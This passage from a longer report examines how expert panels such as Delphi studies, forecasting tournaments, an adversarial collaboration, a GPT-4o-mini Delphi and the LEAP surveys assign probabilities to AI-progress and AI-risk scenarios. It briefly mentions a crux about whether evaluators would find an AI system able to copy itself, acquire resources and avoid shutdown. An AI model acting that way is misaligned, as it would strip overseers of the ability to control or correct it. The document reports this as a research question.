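Suppose 20 experts have to assign probabilities to the first fork of the example tree. A moderator writes exact definitions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and each expert privately gives three probabilities that sum to 100%, with reasons. The moderator removes the names, draws a histogram of the answers for each branch and collects the reasons in one document. In the second round, each expert sees this material next to their own answers and keeps or revises their probabilities. Many moderators ask anyone far from the middle to explain why. After a third round in the same format, the moderator pools the final answers, usually with a mean or a median.

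Anonymity keeps a famous scientist from dominating the panel and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But it also prevents the experts from questioning one another directly, so a misleading summary from the moderator can bias everyone's second answer.

### When to stop

Some moderators stop when the experts agree, for instance when the spread of answers falls below a set limit. Others stop when the answers are stable, meaning that they hardly change between rounds, even if the experts still disagree. In 1975, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed a simple measure of stability that compares the histograms from two rounds. With invented answers from the panel of 20, it works like this:

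| Probability given to rapid progress | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 11–25% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 26–50% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 51–75% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 76–100% | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Between the first two rounds, the histogram's bars change by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 8. Each person who moves shortens one bar and lengthens another, so the moderator halves the total to get 4 net changes, or 20% of the 20 panelists. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer counted anything under 15% as stable, because a few people change their answers every round even when the group's overall distribution isn't shifting. This panel is above that threshold, so it needs another round. The third histogram differs from the second by one net change, or 5%, and the moderator stops.

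At that point, 11 experts put rapid progress at 25% or less and eight put it above 50%. Under an agreement rule, the moderator would have to keep sending questionnaires until enough experts changed their answers to agree. The stability rule allows the study to end with two camps, which is more useful to a planner, who can run a model once with each camp's weight.

However, this measure misses some movement. An expert who raises a probability ninefold, from 1% to 9%, stays in the same bar. If one expert moves from the bottom bar to the top and another does the opposite, the histogram doesn't change. An analyst who has each expert's answers from every round can count both kinds of change.

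### Why panels converge

The best reason for experts to converge is that they have learned from one another. This learning can move the panel's estimates outside their starting range. For example, the two experts who saw different coin flips should both move from 2/3 to 3/4 once they compare notes. If experts only move towards the middle of the histogram, they may be averaging opinions without combining evidence.

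People also change their estimates because they don't want to be the odd one out, or because they assume the majority knows better. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tested this in a Delphi on the goals of a school of education, published in 1971. They told the panel that it had rated one goal highly, when it had actually rated that goal below average. The panel then rated it well above average. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions several times. The answers of those who could see other people's answers converged, and these students became more confident, but their groups' averages got no more accurate.

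A panel can converge without anyone changing an answer if the people with unusual views leave. Michael Bardecki reported in 1984 that participants with extreme views were more likely to drop out of a Delphi. Suppose 272 people give a branch an average probability of 21.6%, and then 58 people whose own average is 35% stop replying. The remaining 214 average 18%. Analysts can check for this by comparing the first answers of those who stayed with those of people who left.

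In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled experiments on the accuracy of Delphi panels. The panels were more accurate than the plain average of separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. Most of the experiments used students and questions whose answers the researchers could look up, so they are weak evidence about specialists forecasting an event decades away.

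Delphi rounds should improve accuracy when the people who know least revise their forecasts the most. Whether this happens appears to depend on what feedback the panel sees. In Rowe and Wright's own experiments, people who read others' reasons changed their forecasts less than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more often improvements. A Delphi on AI milestones that circulates a median without arguments is therefore likely to produce agreement through revisions that are less often improvements.

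### Discussing without having to agree

The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and others developed in Australia, has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and answer privately. They then see everyone's anonymised answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks them to look for different readings of the question, share sources and argue against the prevailing view. Each expert then answers privately again, and the analyst averages the second answers. Experts revise only once, so the protocol needs no stopping rule, and the facilitator never asks the group to agree.

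For a probability, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, and only then a best estimate, an order meant to keep the best estimate from anchoring the other two. For a quantity such as a date, there is a fourth question: how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. Because people choose different levels of confidence, the analyst stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common one:

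new limit = best estimate + (old limit − best estimate) × (common confidence / stated confidence)

Suppose an expert's best guess for automated AI research is 2030, and the expert is 60% sure that the date falls between 2028 and 2034. Converting this range to a common level of 80% increases the distance from 2030 to each limit by a third, so the range becomes about 2027 to 2035. The formula is only a convenience, and the expert might have chosen different limits if asked for an 80% range.

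In tests on geopolitical and environmental questions, experts' second answers were generally more accurate than their first. For a scenario tree, the main advantage of revision is that experts can correct misunderstandings, such as two readings of "largely automated", before the weights are final. Any remaining disagreement is then more likely to be about AI than about what the terms mean.

A 2023 workshop used discussion more loosely. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wrote four scenarios for 2030. Over two days, about 20 AI specialists and professional forecasters worked in mixed teams on events that might lead to each scenario. They put the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. On average, only five or six people forecast each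 question, and Metaculus rated the resilience of the medians as low to moderate.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest recent Delphi on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

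For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards specific to AI, and then assuming "pragmatic" ones. The panel's mean probabilities of catastrophe included these:

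| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

In a scenario tree, each row would be a pair of branch weights, one for each policy. A planner would still need a weight for each policy's being adopted, which the panel did not estimate. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the safeguards short to avoid anchoring people on details, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. The estimate for competitive dynamics may have fallen furthest because experts think racing is easy to restrain, or because they counted ambitious policies as "pragmatic".

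The intervals show how much the means might vary with another sample of similar experts. For weapons and cyberattacks, which 84 people listed as an area of expertise, the interval is more than 12 points wide. The means could vary more with a different questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues' main finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they warn that small changes to the harm scale could move a risk above or below 10%. They had already changed the scale after six people tried out the survey, raising the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

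The panellists had also chosen to answer a survey on AI risk, and each risk was assessed by experts who specialise in it. Both kinds of selection could raise the probabilities. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity.

The study is a weaker test of stability between rounds than its size suggests. Saeri and colleagues considered stability criteria but thought them harder to report and interpret, so they fixed the number of rounds at three. They report the panel's final probabilities but not how far these moved. They have published the data, so anyone could calculate the histogram measure. However, it could overstate stability, because the later questionnaires came with each person's previous answers already filled in. This saved time, but it also meant that an expert who skimmed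 the form would be counted as having reconsidered and kept the same answers. In addition, 58 people, or 21%, did not finish all three rounds.

The experts received each other's reasons, along with histograms and summaries of the comments, some written by AI. A few clearly read them. One was surprised that so few others saw a risk of toxic content in the arts and recreation sector, and spread evidence as a Delphi is meant to allow, by linking to a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbots.

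Saeri and colleagues defined consensus only for the five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. It also required more than 60% of answers to be exactly on the median according to the paper's methods section, but more than 50% according to its supplement.

Among vulnerability ratings, 81% of items with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of items with a median of 3. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because a median of 5 requires at least half the panel to have answered 5, which almost automatically meets the 50% condition.

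The researchers set no consensus rule for the probabilities of harm, because they thought such thresholds unsuitable for whole distributions. The experts' expected levels of harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but the experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, which is the branch weight a planner would most want.

### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants much more time and encouraged them to use it by offering prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of superforecasters or of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

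*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the Institute, reports how the spread (standard deviation) of answers to two AI questions changed during the tournament. One question asked when an AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner. The other asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists.

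| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 38% narrower | 35% wider |
| Bostrom affirms general AI | 42% narrower | 207% wider |

The same process narrowed the spread of estimates in one group and widened it in the other. The result for experts may not mean much, since only nine answered the first question and five the second. If five people say 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, and the person who said 60% switches to 100%, the standard deviation triples, which is about the increase in the table.

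About 30 superforecasters answered each question, so their convergence is harder to dismiss, but the scoring may have encouraged it. Because prizes could not wait for outcomes as late as 2100, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. A forecaster with an unusual view can gain by reporting something closer to the middle of the answers they expect from others.

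The two groups' forecasts remained far apart. At the end, the median superforecaster expected the advanced system in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. The superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom's announcement would come by 2050 was 20.5%, compared with 46% for the AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views on existential threats, despite the incentives and four months of discussion.

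The discussion didn't make people's answers robust to rewording either. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, in a question that labeled such growth "transformative AI". They gave a 3% chance that it would happen by 2100, in a question that mentioned only growth. The second period contains the first, so the second probability should be at least as high. The AI experts' answers conflicted more, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Respondents weren't paid for accuracy, which may have made them careless.

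### Two camps and the questions between them

The tournament may have spread people's attention over too many questions, so in April and May 2023 the Institute brought 22 people together to discuss only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical camp had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement referred the eleven experts in the concerned camp.

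Sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks forecasting the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read, wrote, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median probability | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

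Nearly all the movement in estimates was among the concerned participants, and much of it wasn't due to the debate. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The effect of outside news can therefore be mistaken for persuasion in any study that runs for weeks, including a Delphi.

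The result looks more or less stable depending on the pooling rule. The mean of the two medians fell by a fifth, from 12.6% to 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds stayed just under 2%.

Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive doesn't explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. In a scenario tree, the two camps would agree about that fork and disagree about what comes just after it. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

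The participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change their minds, preferably ones that would be resolved by 2030. The crux that best brought the camps together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned would worry less if no group found this, and the sceptics would worry more if one did, since they distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

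That is very little for the best available question, but there is a mathematical reason why such questions are hard to find. As the first section explained, a person who follows the rules of probability expects their future estimate to equal their present one on average. If two such people agree on how likely a crux is, the expected difference between their future estimates equals their present difference, however much the event would move each of them. A crux can therefore be expected to close the gap only if they disagree about how likely it is.

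An invented pair shows the effect:

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The gap between the concerned person and the sceptic is now 24 points. Finding evidence of danger would widen it to 29.5 points, because the concerned person would react more strongly than the sceptic. Without that finding, the gap would narrow to 9.5 points. An observer who puts the chance of the finding at 35%, halfway between their estimates, expects an average gap of 16.5 points.

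Real opponents apparently don't differ this much about the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the earlier tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress made poor cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

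Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. These habits shift the probabilities at every later branch in the same direction, as do the shared errors that compound fastest along a path.

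One of the more informative cruxes for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but they can't rule out conformity. If people do follow their peers, a camp's views could stay the same for years and then change all at once.

The camps also agreed more when asked a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. A broad branch called "AI goes badly, eventually" would therefore have fairly similar weights in both camps, although the concerned thought disaster before 2100 more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did.

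Small movements also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief and 24% reported none. About 41% gave answers that the researchers classified as "complicated", such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

### Fifty copies of one model

Human panels are slow, and few people can spare 80 hours. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the 2025 paper that proposed expert elicitation for safety arguments, tries a Delphi in which every expert is a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that is now well out of date. The researchers ran 50 copies across 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the previous round and answered again. The panel stopped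 when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

This agreement rule is easy to satisfy when probabilities are low. If half of a panel said 0.12% and half said 20%, like the two camps at the end of the adversarial collaboration, the standard deviation would be 9.9 points, and the program would declare a consensus and stop. A limit on the spread of the log odds would avoid this.

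The researchers first tried the panel on 100 Metaculus questions that were resolved after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and better calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, happened closer to 30% of the time. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions, by giving every one the average rate at which such events happen. The panel was wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053).

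They then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The panel gave a 67% chance that one of these, developers' incentives not to shut a system down, was a real problem. Seven of the eight flaws got between 62% and 73%, although they ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. The model may simply assign a probability of about two thirds to most worries that sound plausible.

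Over ten complete runs, the answer for each flaw had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points, which is rather large for a panel of this size, although the researchers call it consistent. If the answers of 50 independent experts had a standard deviation of 20 points, their average would vary by only 20/√50, or 2.8 points, from one panel to the next. The copies' answers within each run were probably correlated, since they all read the same summaries. The weighting may also have contributed, because copies that changed their answers least between rounds got the most weight, so a few of them could determine much of the result. That rule also treats stability as a sign of accuracy, when a copy may be stable only because it ignores the feedback.

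Repeated runs can't reveal the errors that all the copies share. If the training data made the model too optimistic about company executives, every copy would be too optimistic in every run, whatever its role. When the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones:

| Panel size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
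| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Human experts also share errors because they read the same papers, but they have had different careers, used different data and made different mistakes. Copies of a model have the same training and differ only in the role described in the prompt and in random word choices. The researchers can set how much the copies disagree by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls that randomness, so the spread of answers is not evidence of how uncertain the question is. They chose a high setting of 1.5 to get diverse views and found similar results from about 1 to 1.75, while a setting of 0 made the answers too alike to be useful.

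The remaining noise matters for the intended use because the analysed part of the safety argument depends on seven claims all being true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each claim, or no more than about 0.7 percentage points of doubt. The simulated panel's answers varied by several times that amount from run to run.

The researchers suggest that a panel of both people and models would do better, with the people seeing the models' forecasts and reasons. Using different models would also help, to the extent that their errors differ. But if the humans see a model's number before giving their own, they all get the same anchor, and the panel loses some of the independence it was recruited for. An IDEA-style order avoids this by having the humans answer first and introducing the model's forecast in the discussion afterwards.

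## Two surveys of the same three scenarios for 2030

The slow, moderate and rapid branches of the example tree come from real questionnaires. LEAP's panel assessed them in the summer of 2025, and other experts assessed them in the economic-effects survey between October 2025 and February 2026. LEAP's experts gave rapid progress an average probability of about 22%, and the economists in the later survey gave it 14%. The questions differed, so these figures are not two measurements of the same probability.

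### The scenarios and the two panels

All three scenarios describe the end of 2030. In each, an AI system counts as having an ability only if it is roughly as reliable as people who do the work for a living and its computing costs no more than a professional's 2025 salary for the same working time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated labs, with human assistants, quickly improve things like solar cells | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
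| Freelance software | About half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |
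| Driving | No car can drive everywhere | Robo-taxis go wherever a human driver can | Robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

Because respondents judged only the best overall fit, "slow" also covers futures in which AI hardly improves, and "rapid" also covers futures far beyond the one described. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's researchers, has said the question was not designed to capture such extremes. A planner therefore can't derive the probability of superintelligence by 2030 from the probability given to the rapid scenario.

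LEAP surveys the same people every month for three years. Its panel consists of experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Of the 76 industry experts who completed the first three waves, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The 68 economists in the initial panel were prominent researchers on AI.

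The economic-effects survey was a single questionnaire that took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, Karger and colleagues had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only 24 of the economists worked on AI, while 43 studied growth and technology and two came from a list of especially well-known economists. The economists who replied were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to match the invited group.

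### Vote shares and probabilities

LEAP's first wave asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. The economic-effects survey asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy experts at that date and to give "the probability that a given scenario will be the most commonly selected option".

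LEAP was therefore asking for a share of the vote, and the later survey for the chance of winning it. Suppose three forecasters all tell LEAP that 25% of panelists will choose rapid progress:

| What the forecaster expects | Expected vote share for rapid | Chance that rapid gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| A panel that splits 20% slow, 55% moderate and 25% rapid | 25% | Near 0% |
| A unanimous panel, with a 25% chance that it chooses rapid | 25% | 25% |
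| An even chance that rapid leads a divided panel with 45% of the vote, and otherwise only 5% of the vote for rapid | 25% | 50% |

A scenario with an expected vote share of 25% could in principle have an almost 75% chance of winning. With three options, the winner needs more than a third of the vote, so a scenario that won at least three quarters of the time would have an expected share above 25%.

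The forecaster who expects a unanimous panel is sure that the vote share won't be 25%, but 25% may still be the best answer, depending on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, the forecaster does best by reporting the average of the possible shares, which is 25%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is the median, which is 0%. The LEAP question used squared errors, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, published by the blogger titotal in December 2025. But titotal doubted that many people would work out the best strategy partway through a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what forecasters were being asked to estimate.

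### The dispute over the 23%

When the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, it reported the average vote shares as probabilities: 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the institute had not asked the panel for a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

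In titotal's worked example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

If the 90% and 20% are vote shares instead, the expected share is also 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. The same belief could therefore be recorded as 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on how the respondent read the question.

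At least one panelist misread the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster, had told Bouchard to take the results seriously, but he largely withdrew that advice after realising that he had mistaken the vote share for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Nobody knows how many others made the same mistake, so we can't tell from the data how much of the 23% is a vote share and how much is a probability.

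The Institute's staff defended asking about a future panel. No official source will announce in 2030 that progress was "rapid", so the researchers need a vote to score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Ezra Karger, who leads LEAP, also argued that a panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. Both arguments support asking about the panel, but neither requires asking for vote shares, since the same vote could score forecasts of which scenario will come first. Vote shares do allow finer scoring than a single win or loss.

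A vote share also combines a forecaster's beliefs about AI progress and about the panel. titotal noted that a forecaster may say 50% because they think rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will recognise it, or because they think the panel will answer at random whatever happens. The suggested remedy was to ask separately for the probability of each scenario, the chance that each wins the vote, and the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it came. The 2030 votes could be used to score the last two.

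By early December, the Institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the 23% as a branch weight.

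Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which could lead respondents to treat it as a minimum. She put that scenario's probability below one in a thousand, and noted that the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Murphy replied that some people, by contrast, thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard's estimate looks far too low, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in LEAP's spring 2026 wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028.

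Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, thought the answers made a strong framing effect unlikely. The panel had given the slow scenario only 28%, so most respondents apparently didn't find it wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that a figure of 95% could just as easily have been taken as evidence that the framing hadn't swayed people. She was right that answers to a single version of a question can't show whether its framing affected them. A direct test would add a fourth scenario with almost no progress. Its probability should come entirely from "slow", but some might also come from "moderate" and "rapid", because people judging fault trees moved too little probability into the catch-all branch when other branches were missing.

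If experts can't agree on whether AI in 2025 already matched the slow scenario, a panel in 2030 is unlikely to be unanimous. The more the panel splits, the further vote shares will be from probabilities.

### What the two surveys found

The average answers, in per cent, were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, first wave (vote share) | 29.8 | 47.9 | 22.3 |
| Economists, economic-effects survey | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
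| AI experts, economic-effects survey | 38.1 | 45.9 | 16.1 |
| Superforecasters, economic-effects survey | 45.0 | 42.4 | 12.6 |
| Public, economic-effects survey | 40.8 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

The LEAP figures differ slightly from the published 28% and 23% because they are preliminary averages from 361 experts. The questionnaire for the economic-effects survey showed these preliminary figures just before respondents gave their own answers.

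In February 2026, LEAP's organisers asked their panel about the scenarios again, in an abridged version of the economic-effects survey. This gives a closer comparison, with medians and, in brackets, the range containing the middle half of answers:

| | Slow, economic-effects | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economic-effects | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40 (17–60) | 25 (15–40) | 10 (7–20) | 20 (10–30) |
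| AI experts | 30 (17–60) | 20 (10–30) | 15 (5–20) | 23 (12–30) |
| All experts | 30 (18–60) | 24 (12–31) | 10 (5–20) | 20 (10–30) |
| Superforecasters | 41 (30–66) | 26 (15–34) | 10 (5–15) | 15 (10–28) |
| Public | 30 (20–60) | 28 (20–35) | 19 (5–25) | 20 (15–29) |

"AI experts" here means industry and policy professionals. LEAP's 231 experts also included 51 computer scientists, who gave rapid progress a median probability of 15%, lower than the AI experts or the economists did.

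Every group's median probability for moderate progress was between 45% and 55% in both surveys. Among all experts, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 60% in the economic-effects survey and from 40% to 60% in LEAP. The main difference between the surveys is therefore how experts divided the remaining probability between slow and rapid progress. A planner who cares mostly about rapid progress would get a median probability from LEAP twice as high as from the economic-effects survey.

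### Why the weights differ

Wording could explain much of the gap between LEAP's first wave and the later economists. A vote-share question should give an unlikely scenario a higher number, because some panelists will vote for it even when it loses. Suppose the 2030 panel would split as follows (invented figures, in per cent):

| Scenario with the most votes | Vote for slow | Vote for moderate | Vote for rapid |
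|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Moderate | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Rapid | 5 | 25 | 70 |

An expert who held the economists' average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% should then expect rapid progress to get

0.386 × 5% + 0.474 × 15% + 0.140 × 70% = 18.8%

of the vote. The expected shares for slow and moderate progress would be 34.8% and 46.3%. Changing the question would thus close about half of the gap between the two surveys without any change in belief. If the panel were more divided and the winner got only 60%, with the other votes split in similar proportions, the expected share for rapid progress would be about 21%, close to LEAP's 22%.

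It is less clear whether wording affected the comparison in February. LEAP's organisers were using a shortened form of the economic-effects survey, so they probably asked for probabilities. The published comparison describes the answers as probabilities, but it doesn't reproduce the question, and the first LEAP report also described vote shares as probabilities. If both surveys asked for probabilities, something other than wording must explain why LEAP's median for rapid progress was twice as high.

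Answers for slow progress also varied less in LEAP for every group. The middle half of experts spanned 19 percentage points in LEAP and 42 in the economic-effects survey. Asking for vote shares instead of probabilities would narrow the range, but probably not by this much. With the invented panel, an expert who gave the three scenarios 60%, 35% and 5% would expect slow progress to get 48% of the vote, well above LEAP's upper quartile of 31%. LEAP's panelists may also have remembered the published results of the first wave and stayed close to them.

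The mix of professions explains little of the gap in the February figures. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic-effects survey and 23% of those in LEAP. But LEAP's median for rapid progress was 10 points higher than the other survey's among economists and 8 points higher among AI experts, so most of the difference would remain if the two surveys had the same mix.

Differences between the individual respondents may matter more than their job titles. LEAP's economists specialised in AI, while most of those in the economic-effects survey studied growth and technology more broadly. People who agree to three years of monthly surveys about AI may also expect more from AI than people who agree to one questionnaire. Researchers could test whether specialisation matters by comparing the 24 AI economists in the economic-effects survey with the 54 economists in LEAP's February wave.

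The survey dates could also matter. LEAP's wave ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026, while the other survey had been collecting answers since October. If news in between made rapid progress look likelier, LEAP's figures should be higher. LEAP's own results don't settle this. Its average for rapid progress was 22% in the summer, and its median was 20% in February. If the question switched from vote shares to probabilities, the number should have fallen, so the similar figures could hide a rise in the experts' probabilities. Sorting the economic-effects answers by month of reply would be a better test.

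The public's answers don't isolate any of these causes either. The lower quartile of their probabilities for rapid progress was 5% in one survey and 15% in the other, so the distributions differed even though the medians, 19% and 20%, were almost the same. The medians alone might suggest that neither the date nor the wording had much effect on people without special expertise.

Anchoring is the one explanation that points the wrong way. Respondents to the economic-effects survey had just read that LEAP's experts expected 22.3% of panelists to choose rapid progress. If this influenced them, it should have pulled their answers up, yet they gave lower ones. Suppose each answer was three quarters the person's own belief and one quarter the printed figure. The economists' average belief would then have been

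(14.0% − 0.25 × 22.3%) / 0.75 = 11.2%,

and without the anchor the gap between the surveys would have been wider. Anchoring could also have made the weights for moderate progress look more consistent than they were, since the economists' 47.4% is very close to the 47.9% they had just read. Printing vote shares above a question about probabilities would have encouraged people to confuse the two as well.

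The two surveys differed in wording, respondents and date, so no analysis of the averages can cleanly separate the effects of each. An experiment within LEAP could isolate the effect of wording by giving each version to half the experts in the same month. It would need about 140 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, assuming that answers vary about as much as they did in February. The 231 experts in the February wave would be slightly too few, but the 361 in the first wave would have been enough. Murphy has said that LEAP will include tests of framing.

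In April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers asked when the rapid-progress scenario would arrive, and repeated the question about AI's impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no new weights for the three scenarios. In the same wave, the organisers asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This question also relies on a future vote, but a 50% answer has a clear meaning because the threshold is specified and the answer is a probability.

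The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. It contains no updated probabilities for the scenarios themselves, so anyone who wants to combine these forecasts into an overall risk still has to choose a set from an earlier survey.

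### Disagreement between experts

Murphy and colleagues found a roughly even split between experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement, but this is an average across LEAP's questions and needn't hold for each branch of a tree. The formula from the first section gives a rough split for the economists in the later survey if we use the quartiles of their answers to estimate how much those answers varied.

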